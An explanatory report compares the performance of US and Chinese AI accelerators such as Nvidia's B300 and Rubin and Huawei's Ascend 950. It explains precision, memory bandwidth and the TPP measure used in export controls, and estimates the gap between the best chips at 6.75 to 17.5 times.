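# How far US AI chip designers lead foreign competitors, for how long, and how export controls use the answer

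## What AI chips do and who designs them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, which consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images for games, but their ability to do thousands of small calculations at once also suits AI. US companies design the most powerful accelerators, and one of them, Nvidia, dominates sales. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites a projection that Nvidia will hold 70–75% of the market through the end of the decade. Its main Chinese rival is Huawei, a maker of phones and network equipment whose AI chips are called Ascend. How far Nvidia leads Huawei depends a good deal on the measure used, and choosing sensible measures requires understanding how the chips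 work.

### Inside an accelerator

An AI chip is usually a package of several pieces of silicon, called dies. The logic die does the calculating. Stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), sit next to it, where they store the model's numbers and supply them to the logic die. The logic and memory sit on an interposer, normally a slab of silicon that has dense copper wiring but does no computing. Its thousands of very short connections carry far more data than ordinary memory can send across a circuit board.

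Nvidia (2022) introduced the H100 as its flagship, and it is still the chip that other AI chips are commonly compared with. It has a single logic die of 814 square millimetres with 80 billion transistors, plus five HBM stacks that hold 80 gigabytes (GB). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts the maximum size of a die at roughly 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power per package now join several dies together. Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, has two dies of about the maximum size, with 336 billion transistors in total and 288 GB of memory. Nvidia scheduled the first production shipments for autumn 2026.

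The number of transistors that fit on a die depends on the process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. Node names such as "7 nm" and "3 nm" are now more labels than measurements of anything on the chip, so transistor density is more informative. The Taiwanese process used to make Rubin fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, by Epoch AI's figures, and the best Chinese process in mass production fits 113 million. Higher density allows more arithmetic units in the same area, and a newer node usually also reduces the electricity each operation needs.

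### Precision and the headline number

Manufacturers advertise accelerators by peak operations per second, in trillions (TFLOPS) or quadrillions (PFLOPS). That figure means little without the precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses for each value in a calculation. The usual formats are FP16, FP8 and FP4, with 16, 8 and 4 bits. On the H100, moving from FP16 to FP8 halves the storage for each value and doubles the operations per second. Using fewer bits also makes the values coarser. Four bits can distinguish only sixteen values, so software has to rescale the numbers carefully to keep a model accurate.

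Chip speeds are comparable only at the same numerical precision. At FP8, Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950, reaches 1 PFLOPS, half the H100's almost exactly 2 PFLOPS. The Ascend 950 reaches 2 PFLOPS at FP4, and comparing that figure with the H100's FP8 figure would wrongly suggest that Huawei had drawn level with a 2022 Nvidia chip. Mixing precisions can also distort trends over time. "Huang's law", a popular claim about the pace of GPU progress named after Nvidia's chief executive, compares older chips at FP16 with newer ones at FP4. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) held precision fixed and found that the law gives nearly double the true rate.

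Advertised speeds can also mislead because of sparsity. Nvidia's chips can skip some of the work when at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero, and the company often advertises the speed that this allows. Its datasheet for the H100 lists 3,958 TFLOPS at FP8, with an asterisk. The dense throughput, which doesn't depend on skipping zeros, is 1,979. Most comparisons use the dense figure because models generally don't have zeros in the right places. Halving the advertised figure doesn't always give the dense one. Rubin is advertised at 50 PFLOPS at FP4, which Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem* identifies as a sparse figure, while the industry analysts at SemiAnalysis give 35 for dense work, a ratio of about 1.4 rather than 2.

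### Why arithmetic is only half of it

Even the dense figure is a ceiling, and a chip reaches it only if data arrives fast enough. Moving data is slow and costly compared with calculating. Patel and Singh report that fetching 64 bits from memory outside the logic die takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules of energy, against a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation (the figures are for an older manufacturing process, but the disproportion has persisted). The standard way to reason about this is the roofline model, which caps a chip's speed at

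$$\min(P,\; B \times I)$$

where $P$ is peak operations per second, $B$ is memory bandwidth (the bytes that the chip can move to or from memory each second) and $I$ is the number of operations that the task performs on each byte it fetches. If $I$ is below $P/B$, memory sets the speed and extra arithmetic units sit idle. If $I$ is above it, arithmetic sets the speed. For the H100 at FP8, with 1,979 TFLOPS and 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s), the threshold is about 590 operations per byte.

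Which side of the threshold a job falls on depends on what the chip is doing. In training, a developer makes a model by running enormous amounts of text through it and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. A large training run uses tens of thousands of chips for weeks. Inference is the use of the finished model, and a user expects the result in seconds. It begins with prefill, in which the system processes the whole prompt at once. The system then produces the answer in a second phase, decode, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones.

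An H100 running a model with 70 billion weights shows how the two phases differ. At FP8, the weights fill 70 of the chip's 80 GB of memory. Generating each token requires about 140 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for every weight, which the H100 can do in 0.07 milliseconds at peak speed. But the chip must also read all 70 GB of weights from memory for each token, which takes 21 milliseconds at 3.35 TB/s, about 300 times as long. A single user therefore gets at most 48 tokens a second, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Doubling the chip's bandwidth would nearly double the speed, while doubling its arithmetic capacity would barely change it. During prefill with a 4,000-token prompt, the chip can read each weight once and use it for all 4,000 tokens. Reading the weights still takes 21 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes about 280, so more bandwidth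 would make little difference.

Real services are less extreme, because operators batch many users' requests together and the chip produces a token for each user every time it reads the weights. But each conversation has its own key-value cache, a running store of intermediate results that the chip must reread for each new token, so batching can't spread that reading across users. For a 70-billion-weight model of the Llama 3 family, Patel and Singh calculate that the cache takes up 1.3 GB at 4,000 tokens of conversation and 43 GB at 128,000, using 16-bit numbers.

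"Arithmetic limits prefill, memory limits decode" is a good rule with known exceptions. *SPAD*, a 2025 proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, modelled an H100 and found that very short or very long prompts push prefill towards the memory limit, and that large batches push decode towards the arithmetic limit. Training mostly behaves like prefill. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) use this resemblance to explain why chips derived from training hardware are inefficient at decode, noting that nobody had designed a mainstream GPU for decode alone.

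Chip companies have started to design products around this distinction. Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same logic die but different memory. The 950PR, for prefill, has 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, and the 950DT, for decode, has 4 TB/s. Nvidia now pairs Rubin with the Groq 3, a separate chip, and assigns them different phases of the work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

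A gap between the two companies in arithmetic therefore affects different jobs than a gap in bandwidth, and speed in use depends on the model as well as the chip. In December 2026 the Chinese AI company MiniMax announced that its M4 model, running on the 950DT, produced 1,589 tokens per second per chip in decode, and said this matched rival models on Nvidia's GB300 system (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). Because the models differed, the result could reflect a lighter model as easily as a good chip.

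### Who designs, who manufactures

Nvidia designs chips and has other companies make them. Its American competitors AMD, Google and Amazon do the same. AMD also sells GPUs, while Google and Amazon design accelerators for their own cloud services, recently Ironwood and Trainium3. In its *2026 Annual Report* Nvidia names TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea as suppliers of its silicon wafers. It buys memory from SK Hynix and Samsung, both Korean, and from Micron, which is American. It relies on CoWoS, TSMC's technology for mounting logic and memory on an interposer, and on contractors such as Taiwan's Hon Hai for assembly and testing. Nvidia describes the supply chain as concentrated mainly in Asia. In June 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced an agreement with SK Hynix on the supply of advanced memory and joint development of memory for the Rubin generation.

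Huawei's supply chain is meant to be entirely Chinese, but the company has relied on the same foreign suppliers as Nvidia. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its leading chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Among the Chinese suppliers, SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, makes the logic. CXMT, the country's largest memory manufacturer, and the smaller XMC are only beginning to produce HBM in quantity, and Epoch AI judges Chinese HBM to be two generations behind the best.

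The US lead in AI chips is therefore partly a lead in access to Taiwanese factories and Korean memory. It can't be split cleanly into a design share and a manufacturing share, because designers work around what the factory can deliver. Huawei gave the Ascend 950 two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, where the 910C had two of about 665. Epoch AI attributes the change to SMIC's less mature process, on which too few large dies would have worked because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. The slower memory in the 950PR probably has a similar origin, since CXMT could supply plenty of ordinary low-power memory in early 2026 but very little HBM. Both explanations are inferences from outside the company, though they fit the timing well. If they are right, some of what looks like weaker design is a sensible response to weaker suppliers, and the lead could shrink or grow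 with no change in the talent of either company's engineers.

### Four questions about the lead

The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since August 2022, when it announced licensing requirements that covered Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report*. Both supporters and opponents of these limits cite the size of the US lead. Supporters see a wide gap as an advantage worth keeping and as a sign that the limits work. Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to export controls, which cut China off from the most advanced chipmaking machines and from foreign HBM. Opponents reply that the limits create the competitor they are meant to hold back. Nvidia argues in its annual report that its effective exclusion from China's data-centre market has helped rivals build larger developer and customer communities, which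 they can use to challenge it worldwide. Because the lead is partly a result of the policy it is used to justify, it is awkward evidence for either side.

Much of this argument goes wrong because "how far ahead?" can mean four things. The first is the gap, which is the ratio between the two sides' best chips on a stated measure at a stated date. Nvidia's B300 delivers 13.5 PFLOPS at FP4 and Huawei's Ascend 950 delivers 2, so the gap on that measure is 6.75-fold. The second is the lag, which is the number of years between Nvidia shipping a given level of performance and Huawei shipping it. Epoch AI puts the lag at about four years because the 950 performs FP8 arithmetic at roughly half the speed of the H100, which began shipping in 2022. Half is not a match, so on arithmetic alone the lag is more than four years, though the 950DT does roughly match the H100 on memory bandwidth. The third is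 how long the lead will last, which has to be forecast. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. The fourth is total computing power, which depends on both the number and the quality of the chips each side makes. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will amount to less than 4% of Nvidia's.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A four-year lag does not mean that Huawei will catch up in four years, since Nvidia will have improved its own chips by then. The gap can also widen while the lag stays the same. Epoch AI expects the ratio between the best chips to reach about 17.5 in 2027, with Huawei still roughly four years behind. Huawei's share of production also does not measure China's share of computing power, because other Chinese firms design accelerators too. In addition, analysts told the Associated Press in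 September 2026 that AI training in China still often relies on American chips (*Huawei unveils new chip technologies*, 2026).

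## Choosing which firms and chips to compare

Any estimate of the US lead compares two chips, and which two are chosen can change the answer several-fold. The usual choice is Nvidia's best chip and Huawei's best, but both countries have other chip designers, and both companies offer more than one chip.

### American designers besides Nvidia

Judged by published specifications, Nvidia has lost most of its lead over AMD. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the fastest data-centre GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released each year from 2017 to 2025. In 2017, Nvidia's V100 was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's MI25 at FP16, because Nvidia had just introduced Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small grids of numbers directly. AMD added similar circuits in 2020, and in 2025 its MI355X was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's B300.

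Other precisions give very different ratios for the same two 2025 chips. Nvidia leads 7.15-fold at FP32, while AMD leads almost 63-fold at FP64, a precision that matters for physics simulations but hardly at all for AI. With each chip at its fastest precision, Nvidia is still generally ahead, though AMD is catching up. The chips have similar memory, since both companies use HBM.

The study matches chips by release year, which sometimes produces odd pairs. AMD's entry for 2022 is the MI210, which has half the memory of the MI250X that AMD had released a year earlier. The H100, new that year, is therefore compared with a chip that wasn't AMD's best. Intel's Max 1550 roughly matched the H100 at FP16 in 2023, but Intel's entry for 2024 is a more general-purpose device, so the company seems to lose ground. Comparing the best chips on sale at a given date would avoid both problems.

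AMD's current flagship is the MI455X. *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026) gives its peak as 40.26 PFLOPS at FP4, somewhat above the 35 that Tom's Hardware lists for Nvidia's Rubin. *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Helios, the rack-sized system that houses the MI455X, began shipping in early November 2026. AMD also claims up to 30% more throughput than Rubin on one large model, but it ran that test itself.

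Google and Amazon build less powerful chips and connect more of them. The eighth generation of Google's accelerators, called TPUs, includes the 8t for training and the 8i for inference, and up to 9,600 8t chips can work together in one system (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*). Amazon's Trainium3 has been available since December 2025, and its specifications come from AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025).

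| Accelerator | Designer | Peak arithmetic (PFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI455X | AMD | 40.3 at FP4 | 432 | 23.3 |
| Rubin | Nvidia | 35 at FP4 | 288 | 22 |
| TPU 8t | Google | 12.6 at FP4 | 216 | 6.5 |
| TPU 8i | Google | 10.1 at FP4 | 288 | 8.6 |
| Trainium3 | Amazon | 2.5 at FP8 | 144 | 4.9 |
| Ascend 950DT | Huawei | 2 at FP4, 1 at FP8 | 144 | 4 |

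Leaving Nvidia out doesn't reduce the US lead in peak arithmetic. AMD's MI455X has about 20 times the FP4 speed of Huawei's chip, while Nvidia's Rubin has 17.5 times. If AMD is left out too, Google's TPU 8t still leads about sixfold. Amazon's chip is much closer to Huawei's, with 2.5 times the speed at FP8 and only slightly more memory bandwidth.

Without Nvidia, the US would mainly lose software and supply. Del Sozzo and colleagues judge that CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, is still ahead of AMD's and Intel's equivalents in efficiency, adoption and support from other software. They conclude that the narrower hardware gap isn't enough to threaten Nvidia's dominance. Google is becoming more of an alternative. It has nearly 100 TPU customers and now lets them install the chips in their own data centres (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). But Amazon still buys heavily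 from Nvidia. Its cloud division says it has the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and will add 2 million more within two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*).

### Huawei as a stand-in for China

Epoch AI treats Huawei as a proxy for China's progress in making its own AI chips. This is reasonable because Huawei supplied about half of the AI chips that Chinese companies shipped within China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*. Huawei also publishes a roadmap with specifications, which makes its future chips easier to assess.

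Huawei's domestic rivals also face much the same manufacturing limits. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, reports that Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu, Moore Threads and others rely on the same SMIC process as Huawei, called N+2. SMIC has a newer process, N+3, but TrendForce estimates that only about 20% of the chips made with it work. But Epoch AI believes Huawei makes the Ascend 950 on N+3. If so, Huawei has a manufacturing advantage over its domestic rivals, and using Huawei as the proxy makes the rest of the Chinese industry look better than it is.

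A comparison with Huawei alone could miss a better design from another company, most obviously Alibaba. In January 2026 Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, unveiled the Zhenwu 810E, reportedly comparable to the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules. T-Head followed it with the M890, for which it claimed three times the performance of its predecessor, according to The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs*. *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in September T-Head announced the V900, supposedly three times faster than the M890 and the most powerful Chinese AI chip, with mass production due in early 2027. Multiplying these claims together would be a mistake, because "three times the performance" could refer to arithmetic at a new, lower precision or to speed on a favourable task.

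Even ordinary specifications for Chinese chips need checking. Tom's Hardware reports that the 810E has 96 GB of HBM2, an older generation of HBM, with a bandwidth of about 700 GB/s. But 96 GB would normally take at least six HBM2 stacks, which together should deliver about 1,500 GB/s. The 700 GB/s figure may instead be the speed of the links between chips.

For the other Chinese designers, there is better evidence of demand than of performance:

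- **Cambricon** sells the Siyuan 590 and planned to launch the 690 in 2026. Tom's Hardware ranks the 590 behind Huawei's and Baidu's chips. Even so, the company's revenue rose 108% in the first half of 2026, to 6 billion yuan, according to Li (2026), in *Cambricon AI chip revenue doubles as China demand surges*, and 104% in the third quarter, according to Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026).
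- **Baidu** announced the M100 for 2026 and the M300 for 2027. Tom's Hardware looked for direct comparisons with Nvidia's chips and found none.
- **Hygon** also reported strong growth in revenue and profit in October 2026, according to Ge (2026), in *Chart of the Day*.
- **Moore Threads**, which a former head of Nvidia's China business founded in 2020, makes general-purpose GPUs such as the MTT S5000.

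Sales figures like Cambricon's are weak evidence of quality, because buyers who can't get Nvidia's best chips will take what is available.

Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller company, has made the most striking recent claim. At a media day in October 2026, it ran its Tiangai 300 against Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. The two performed similarly, according to Leiphone's *天数智芯天垓300实测对标H200，国产GPU接下来拼什么？*. The H200 has about twice the FP8 arithmetic throughput of Huawei's Ascend 950. But a company chooses what to show at its own event, and a task that depends mostly on memory could hide a large deficit in arithmetic. Huawei is still the best basis for a central estimate, though anyone making one should check whether another Chinese company is shipping something better.

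### Designers in South Korea, Japan and Europe

Unlike Chinese companies, designers in South Korea, Japan and Europe can buy access to the best factories and memory. Their lag behind Nvidia therefore helps indicate how much of Huawei's lag comes from restricted access and how much from design.

The South Korean startup Rebellions offers the most useful comparison. In 2025 it presented the Rebel-Quad, which combines four dies made on Samsung's 4 nm process with 144 GB of recent HBM. Rebellions is far smaller than Huawei, but its chip's stated peak of 2 PFLOPS at FP8 equals the H100's and is twice the Ascend 950's. Nvidia's B300 reaches about 5 PFLOPS at FP8, which is 2.5 times the Rebel-Quad's peak and five times the Ascend's.

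The factor of 2.5 is only a rough measure of the design gap, and the remaining factor of 2 is only a rough measure of the manufacturing gap. The 2.5 also reflects differences between Samsung's and TSMC's processes, and the different sizes, prices and power limits that the two chip designers chose. Huawei has much more money and many more engineers than Rebellions, so it could probably have made a better chip with the same factory and memory. If so, the factor of 2 understates how much restricted access holds Huawei back.

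FuriosaAI, another South Korean startup, is an example of how much those choices matter. Its RNGD chip, made by TSMC, reaches 512 TFLOPS at FP8, about a quarter of the H100's speed. But FuriosaAI designed the chip to run in ordinary air-cooled servers, so it draws 180 watts, while the H100 draws up to 700. Their speeds per watt are about equal. Anyone ranking the two by peak speed would wrongly attribute the gap to poor engineering, when it comes from FuriosaAI's choice of market.

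The experience of Japanese and European chip designers suggests that access to good factories is not enough to compete. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, designed the MN-Core chips in a supercomputer that topped the world energy-efficiency ranking in 2020 and 2021, but it never became a major supplier. Graphcore, a British designer that used TSMC, struggled to find customers, and the Japanese investor SoftBank bought it in 2024. European governments often buy American chips. Peddie lists new supercomputers in France, Germany and Finland that will use AMD's MI430X, and the contract for the Finnish system alone is worth €387.8 million. Part of these designers' problem is probably a lack of customers and software, which peak specifications don't measure. Epoch AI likewise names manufacturing and software as China's two bottlenecks in computing power.

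Transistor counts offer a more direct way to separate manufacturing from design. At SMIC's density of 113 million transistors per square millimetre, the Ascend 950's 800 square millimetres of logic can hold at most 90 billion. Rubin has 336 billion, at least 3.7 times as many, and does 17.5 times as much FP4 arithmetic. That leaves a factor of at most 4.7 for other differences, including design, clock speed and power. Because a better manufacturing process improves both clock speed and power, the design gap could be much smaller than 4.7.

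These comparisons suggest that restricted access explains a large part of Huawei's disadvantage, and that Nvidia would probably still be ahead without the restrictions. They aren't precise enough to divide the disadvantage into exact shares, such as 60% manufacturing and 40% design.

### Rules for matching chips

Any measure of the gap should compare chips that are shipping at the same time. Alibaba's V900 is due in early 2027, so it should be compared with whatever Nvidia is selling then, not with the B300. On the US side, Amazon expects Trainium4 to arrive in the second half of 2027 with ten times the computing performance of Trainium3, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026). Comparing it with the Ascend 950 would give the US about a year of extra progress. A company may also deliver a few samples long before it can fill large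 orders, so the date of volume shipment is safer to use than the date of first delivery.

A fair comparison also uses whole packages, because the number of dies inside them varies. The MI455X has eight compute dies, for example, while the Ascend 950 has two. Google's TPU 8i Max puts two existing chips into one package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, which raises performance per package without improving the silicon. Comparing packages with larger systems causes bigger errors. A Trainium3 has about half the FP8 speed of a B300, yet Tom's Hardware notes that Amazon's server matches Nvidia's 72-GPU rack by using 144 chips.

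Helper chips complicate comparisons. Amazon's new Trainium3SR system adds a separate chip with very fast memory to handle decode. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) reports that this raises the peak speed of Amazon's own Ergo model from 400 tokens a second to 2,200. A comparison of complete systems should include that increase, but a comparison of single packages should not attribute it to Trainium3.

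The chips should also be for the same class of use. Huawei's Ascend 950PR is designed for prefill and uses cheaper memory than HBM. Nvidia's B300 has nearly seven times its FP4 arithmetic and five times its memory bandwidth, but the 950PR's closest Nvidia counterpart is the RTX Pro 6000, a card for graphics and lighter AI work that went on sale in 2025. The server version of that card, at about 2 PFLOPS of dense FP4 and 1.6 TB/s, matches the 950PR on arithmetic and memory bandwidth, though it has 96 GB of memory to the 950PR's 128 GB. It has 92 billion transistors, compared with at most 90 billion for the 950PR. The two chips therefore do about the same amount of FP4 arithmetic per transistor, which is another reason not to treat the whole factor of 4.7 as a difference in skill.

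This match doesn't show that Huawei is a year behind Nvidia, because the RTX Pro 6000 is a secondary product that Nvidia sells alongside much faster ones, while Huawei has nothing with higher arithmetic throughput than the 950PR. The RTX Pro 6000 is the fairer comparison for a customer choosing hardware for prefill. An estimate of the lead at the frontier should instead compare the 950DT with the best Nvidia accelerator shipping in volume on the same date.

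## Measuring the gap in processing power

Raw speeds are hard to compare because chips work at different precisions. US export rules deal with this by using total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each value. The definition comes from the US Commerce Department agency that writes and applies export controls, and appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

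$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Chipmakers count this as two operations in their datasheets, which is why the formula has a 2. Datasheet speeds therefore already include the 2, and TPP is the dense speed in TFLOPS multiplied by the bit length. If a chip supports several precisions, its TPP is the highest result.

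The H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 at FP8 and 989 × 16 = 15,824 at FP16. Switching to the coarser format barely changes the result because the chip's speed doubles when the number of bits halves.

Nvidia's B300 is an exception to this pattern. It reaches about 5 PFLOPS at FP8, for a TPP of roughly 40,000, but 13.5 PFLOPS at FP4, for a TPP of 54,000. Halving the bits nearly triples its speed because Nvidia built in extra capacity for FP4. The higher result counts, so a B300 has a TPP of 54,000 even if its owner never uses FP4.

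Huawei's Ascend 950 has a TPP of 8,000 at both FP8 and FP4. The older Ascend 910C has no native FP8 support, so its TPP is based on its FP16 performance. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the 910C's TPP at 80% of the H200's. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic performance as the H100, so 80% is about 12,700, which corresponds to 790 TFLOPS at FP16.

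| Chip | Peak dense speed (TFLOPS) | TPP | Multiple of the Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 1,000 at FP8, 2,000 at FP4 | 8,000 | 1 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 790 at FP16 | about 12,700 | 1.6 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 at FP8 | 15,832 | 2.0 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | about 2,500 at FP8 | about 20,000 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 at FP4 | 54,000 | 6.75 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 35,000 at FP4 | 140,000 | 17.5 |
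| AMD MI455X | 40,260 at FP4 | about 161,000 | 20 |

### Why Huawei's newer chip scores lower

The Ascend 950 replaced the 910C as Huawei's flagship in 2026, yet its TPP is 37% lower. The whole drop comes from its smaller dies, which have about 800 square millimetres of logic, 40% less than the 910C's total of about 1,330. The 950's TPP per square millimetre is slightly higher, at 10 against 9.5.

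Huawei probably shrank the dies to get more working ones from SMIC. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of good dies shrinks exponentially as the dies get larger. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips worked, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would. The same rule gives 35% for the 950's dies and 18% for dies the size of the 910C's. A wafer of the smaller dies would therefore produce about 3.3 times as many working ones, and although each does less, the wafer's total processing power would roughly double. This estimate is rough, because the 70% is only an assumption and manufacturers can often switch off the faulty parts of a die and sell the rest. The real benefit may well be smaller, but a company with few good wafers still has a strong reason to accept a weaker chip.

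McGuire offers a less flattering but compatible explanation. The drop could mean that SMIC was struggling to make advanced chips for Huawei, and that TSMC made the logic in most or even all of the stronger 910Cs. If so, the 910C's score overstates what China's own factories could do in 2025, and the 950 is the better guide.

Huawei also used some of the 950's chip area for features that TPP doesn't count. Earlier Ascend chips were hard to program and couldn't run software written for Nvidia's GPUs. Epoch AI notes that the 950 adds hardware support for SIMT, the way of organising parallel work that underlies Nvidia's CUDA. That should help developers port their code, but it leaves less room for arithmetic units.

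For many buyers, the 950 is faster than the 910C despite its lower TPP. The 910C has to run FP8 and FP4 models on its FP16 circuits, at 790 TFLOPS at best, while the 950 reaches 1,000 TFLOPS at FP8 and 2,000 at FP4. The 910C is likely to be faster only at FP16, where the 950 would reach about 500 TFLOPS if its speed halves from FP8 to FP16, as the H100's does.

### Five times or 6.75 times

McGuire found that the best US chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. Nine months later, Epoch AI estimated that they were 6.75 times as powerful. Both estimates are consistent with the same Nvidia chip, the B300, and most of the difference comes from Huawei's side of the comparison, so the two figures don't by themselves show that Nvidia is pulling further ahead.

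McGuire compared the highest-TPP chip that each company was selling, which for Huawei was the 910C. Dividing the B300's TPP of 54,000 by the 910C's 12,700 gives 4.3, a little short of five. McGuire probably used a higher speed for the B300, since Nvidia rates the version in its GB300 racks at 15 PFLOPS, which raises the TPP to 60,000 and the gap to 4.7. Epoch AI used the lower B300 speed but compared the chip with Huawei's 950. That change of Huawei chip alone widens the gap from 4.3 to 6.75.

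The choice of precision matters nearly as much. At FP8, the B300 is about five times as fast as the 950. This matches McGuire's figure but doesn't confirm it, because the two comparisons use different Huawei chips and different precisions.

| Nvidia chip | Huawei chip | Basis | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 910C | TPP | 4.3 |
| B300 | 950 | FP8 speed | about 5 |
| B300 | 950 | FP4 speed or TPP | 6.75 |
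| Rubin | 910C | TPP | 11 |
| B300 | 910C | Speed at each chip's lowest precision | 17 |
| Rubin | 950 | FP4 speed or TPP | 17.5 |

The 17-fold gap between the B300 and the 910C compares FP4 operations on the first with FP16 operations on the second. A customer whose model runs well at FP4 really would get up to 17 times as many operations from the B300, since the 910C can't speed up by using fewer bits. But the comparison is a mistake for a regulator who wants one number for all purposes. McGuire acknowledges that TPP leaves out the benefit of using fewer bits and that including it would widen the US lead. TPP in effect counts an operation with a quarter of the bits as a quarter of an operation, while a raw comparison counts it as a whole one. The right weight depends on how much accuracy the model loses with fewer bits.

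The 950 at FP4 is the most sensible basis for estimating the gap at the frontier in late 2026, because it is Huawei's current design and supports the low precisions that companies increasingly use for inference. An estimate for FP16 work should use the 910C instead. Huawei was still making it in 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to make up more than a quarter of that year's Ascend production.

### Whether to count Rubin

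*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarised Epoch AI's findings in September and rounded the gap to seven. It compared Huawei's 950 with Nvidia's B300 because the newer Rubin had barely begun to ship.

By late November, Rubin was shipping in volume. Nvidia announced on 17 November that its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 of the new GPUs, had shipped. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) reports that racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, and that Nvidia called the production ramp the fastest in its history. Such announcements could refer to a few early systems, so revenue is better evidence of volume. Rubin brought in $20 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). This was about 19% of Nvidia's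 data-centre revenue and matched the company's August forecast, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*.

Nvidia hasn't said how many units it shipped or what it charged. If a rack sold for $5 million, $20 billion would buy 4,000 racks, or 288,000 GPUs. At $10 million a rack, it would buy 144,000 GPUs. These prices are illustrative, but at either one Rubin would pass any reasonable test of volume.

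We have less evidence about the 950DT, the version of Huawei's chip with faster memory. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that the first cluster built on it began operating in mid-November and cost 1 billion yuan ($150 million). Even if all of that had gone on chips at $20,000 each, it would have bought only 7,500. Huawei had also planned to sell access to Ascend 950 clusters through its cloud service, in China from 30 September and abroad from 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). The number of 950DTs shipped hardly matters for measuring arithmetic performance, though, because the 950PR has the same logic and Huawei was already mass-producing it in the first quarter of 2026.

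The gap between the best Nvidia and Huawei chips shipping in volume is therefore 17.5 with Rubin, which is the right figure for the frontier as of December 2026. The figure without Rubin, 6.75, is still useful because Rubin made up less than a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre sales and most customers were still receiving older chips.

Another option is to compare the average chip each company makes. Epoch AI estimates both companies' 2026 output in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one H100. Dividing those totals by the number of chips gives 3.9 H100-equivalents for the average Nvidia chip and 0.59 for the average Ascend, a 6.6-fold gap. The gap will widen as Rubin takes a larger share of production, even if neither company releases anything new.

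### Per dollar and per watt

Huawei's chips compare better on performance per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that a B300 costs roughly $40,000 and a 950DT about $20,000. At FP4, the B300 then provides 0.34 TFLOPS per dollar and the 950DT 0.10, which narrows the gap from 6.75x to about 3.4x.

The Huawei price is a guess, as Epoch AI makes clear, and the gap is proportional to it. The gap would be a factor of 1.7 at $10,000 and 5.1 at $30,000. Huawei would have to charge less than $6,000 to match the B300's arithmetic per dollar. Rubin is probably better value than the B300. It has 2.6 times the B300's FP4 speed, so it would be worse value on this measure only if it cost more than about $104,000 per GPU.

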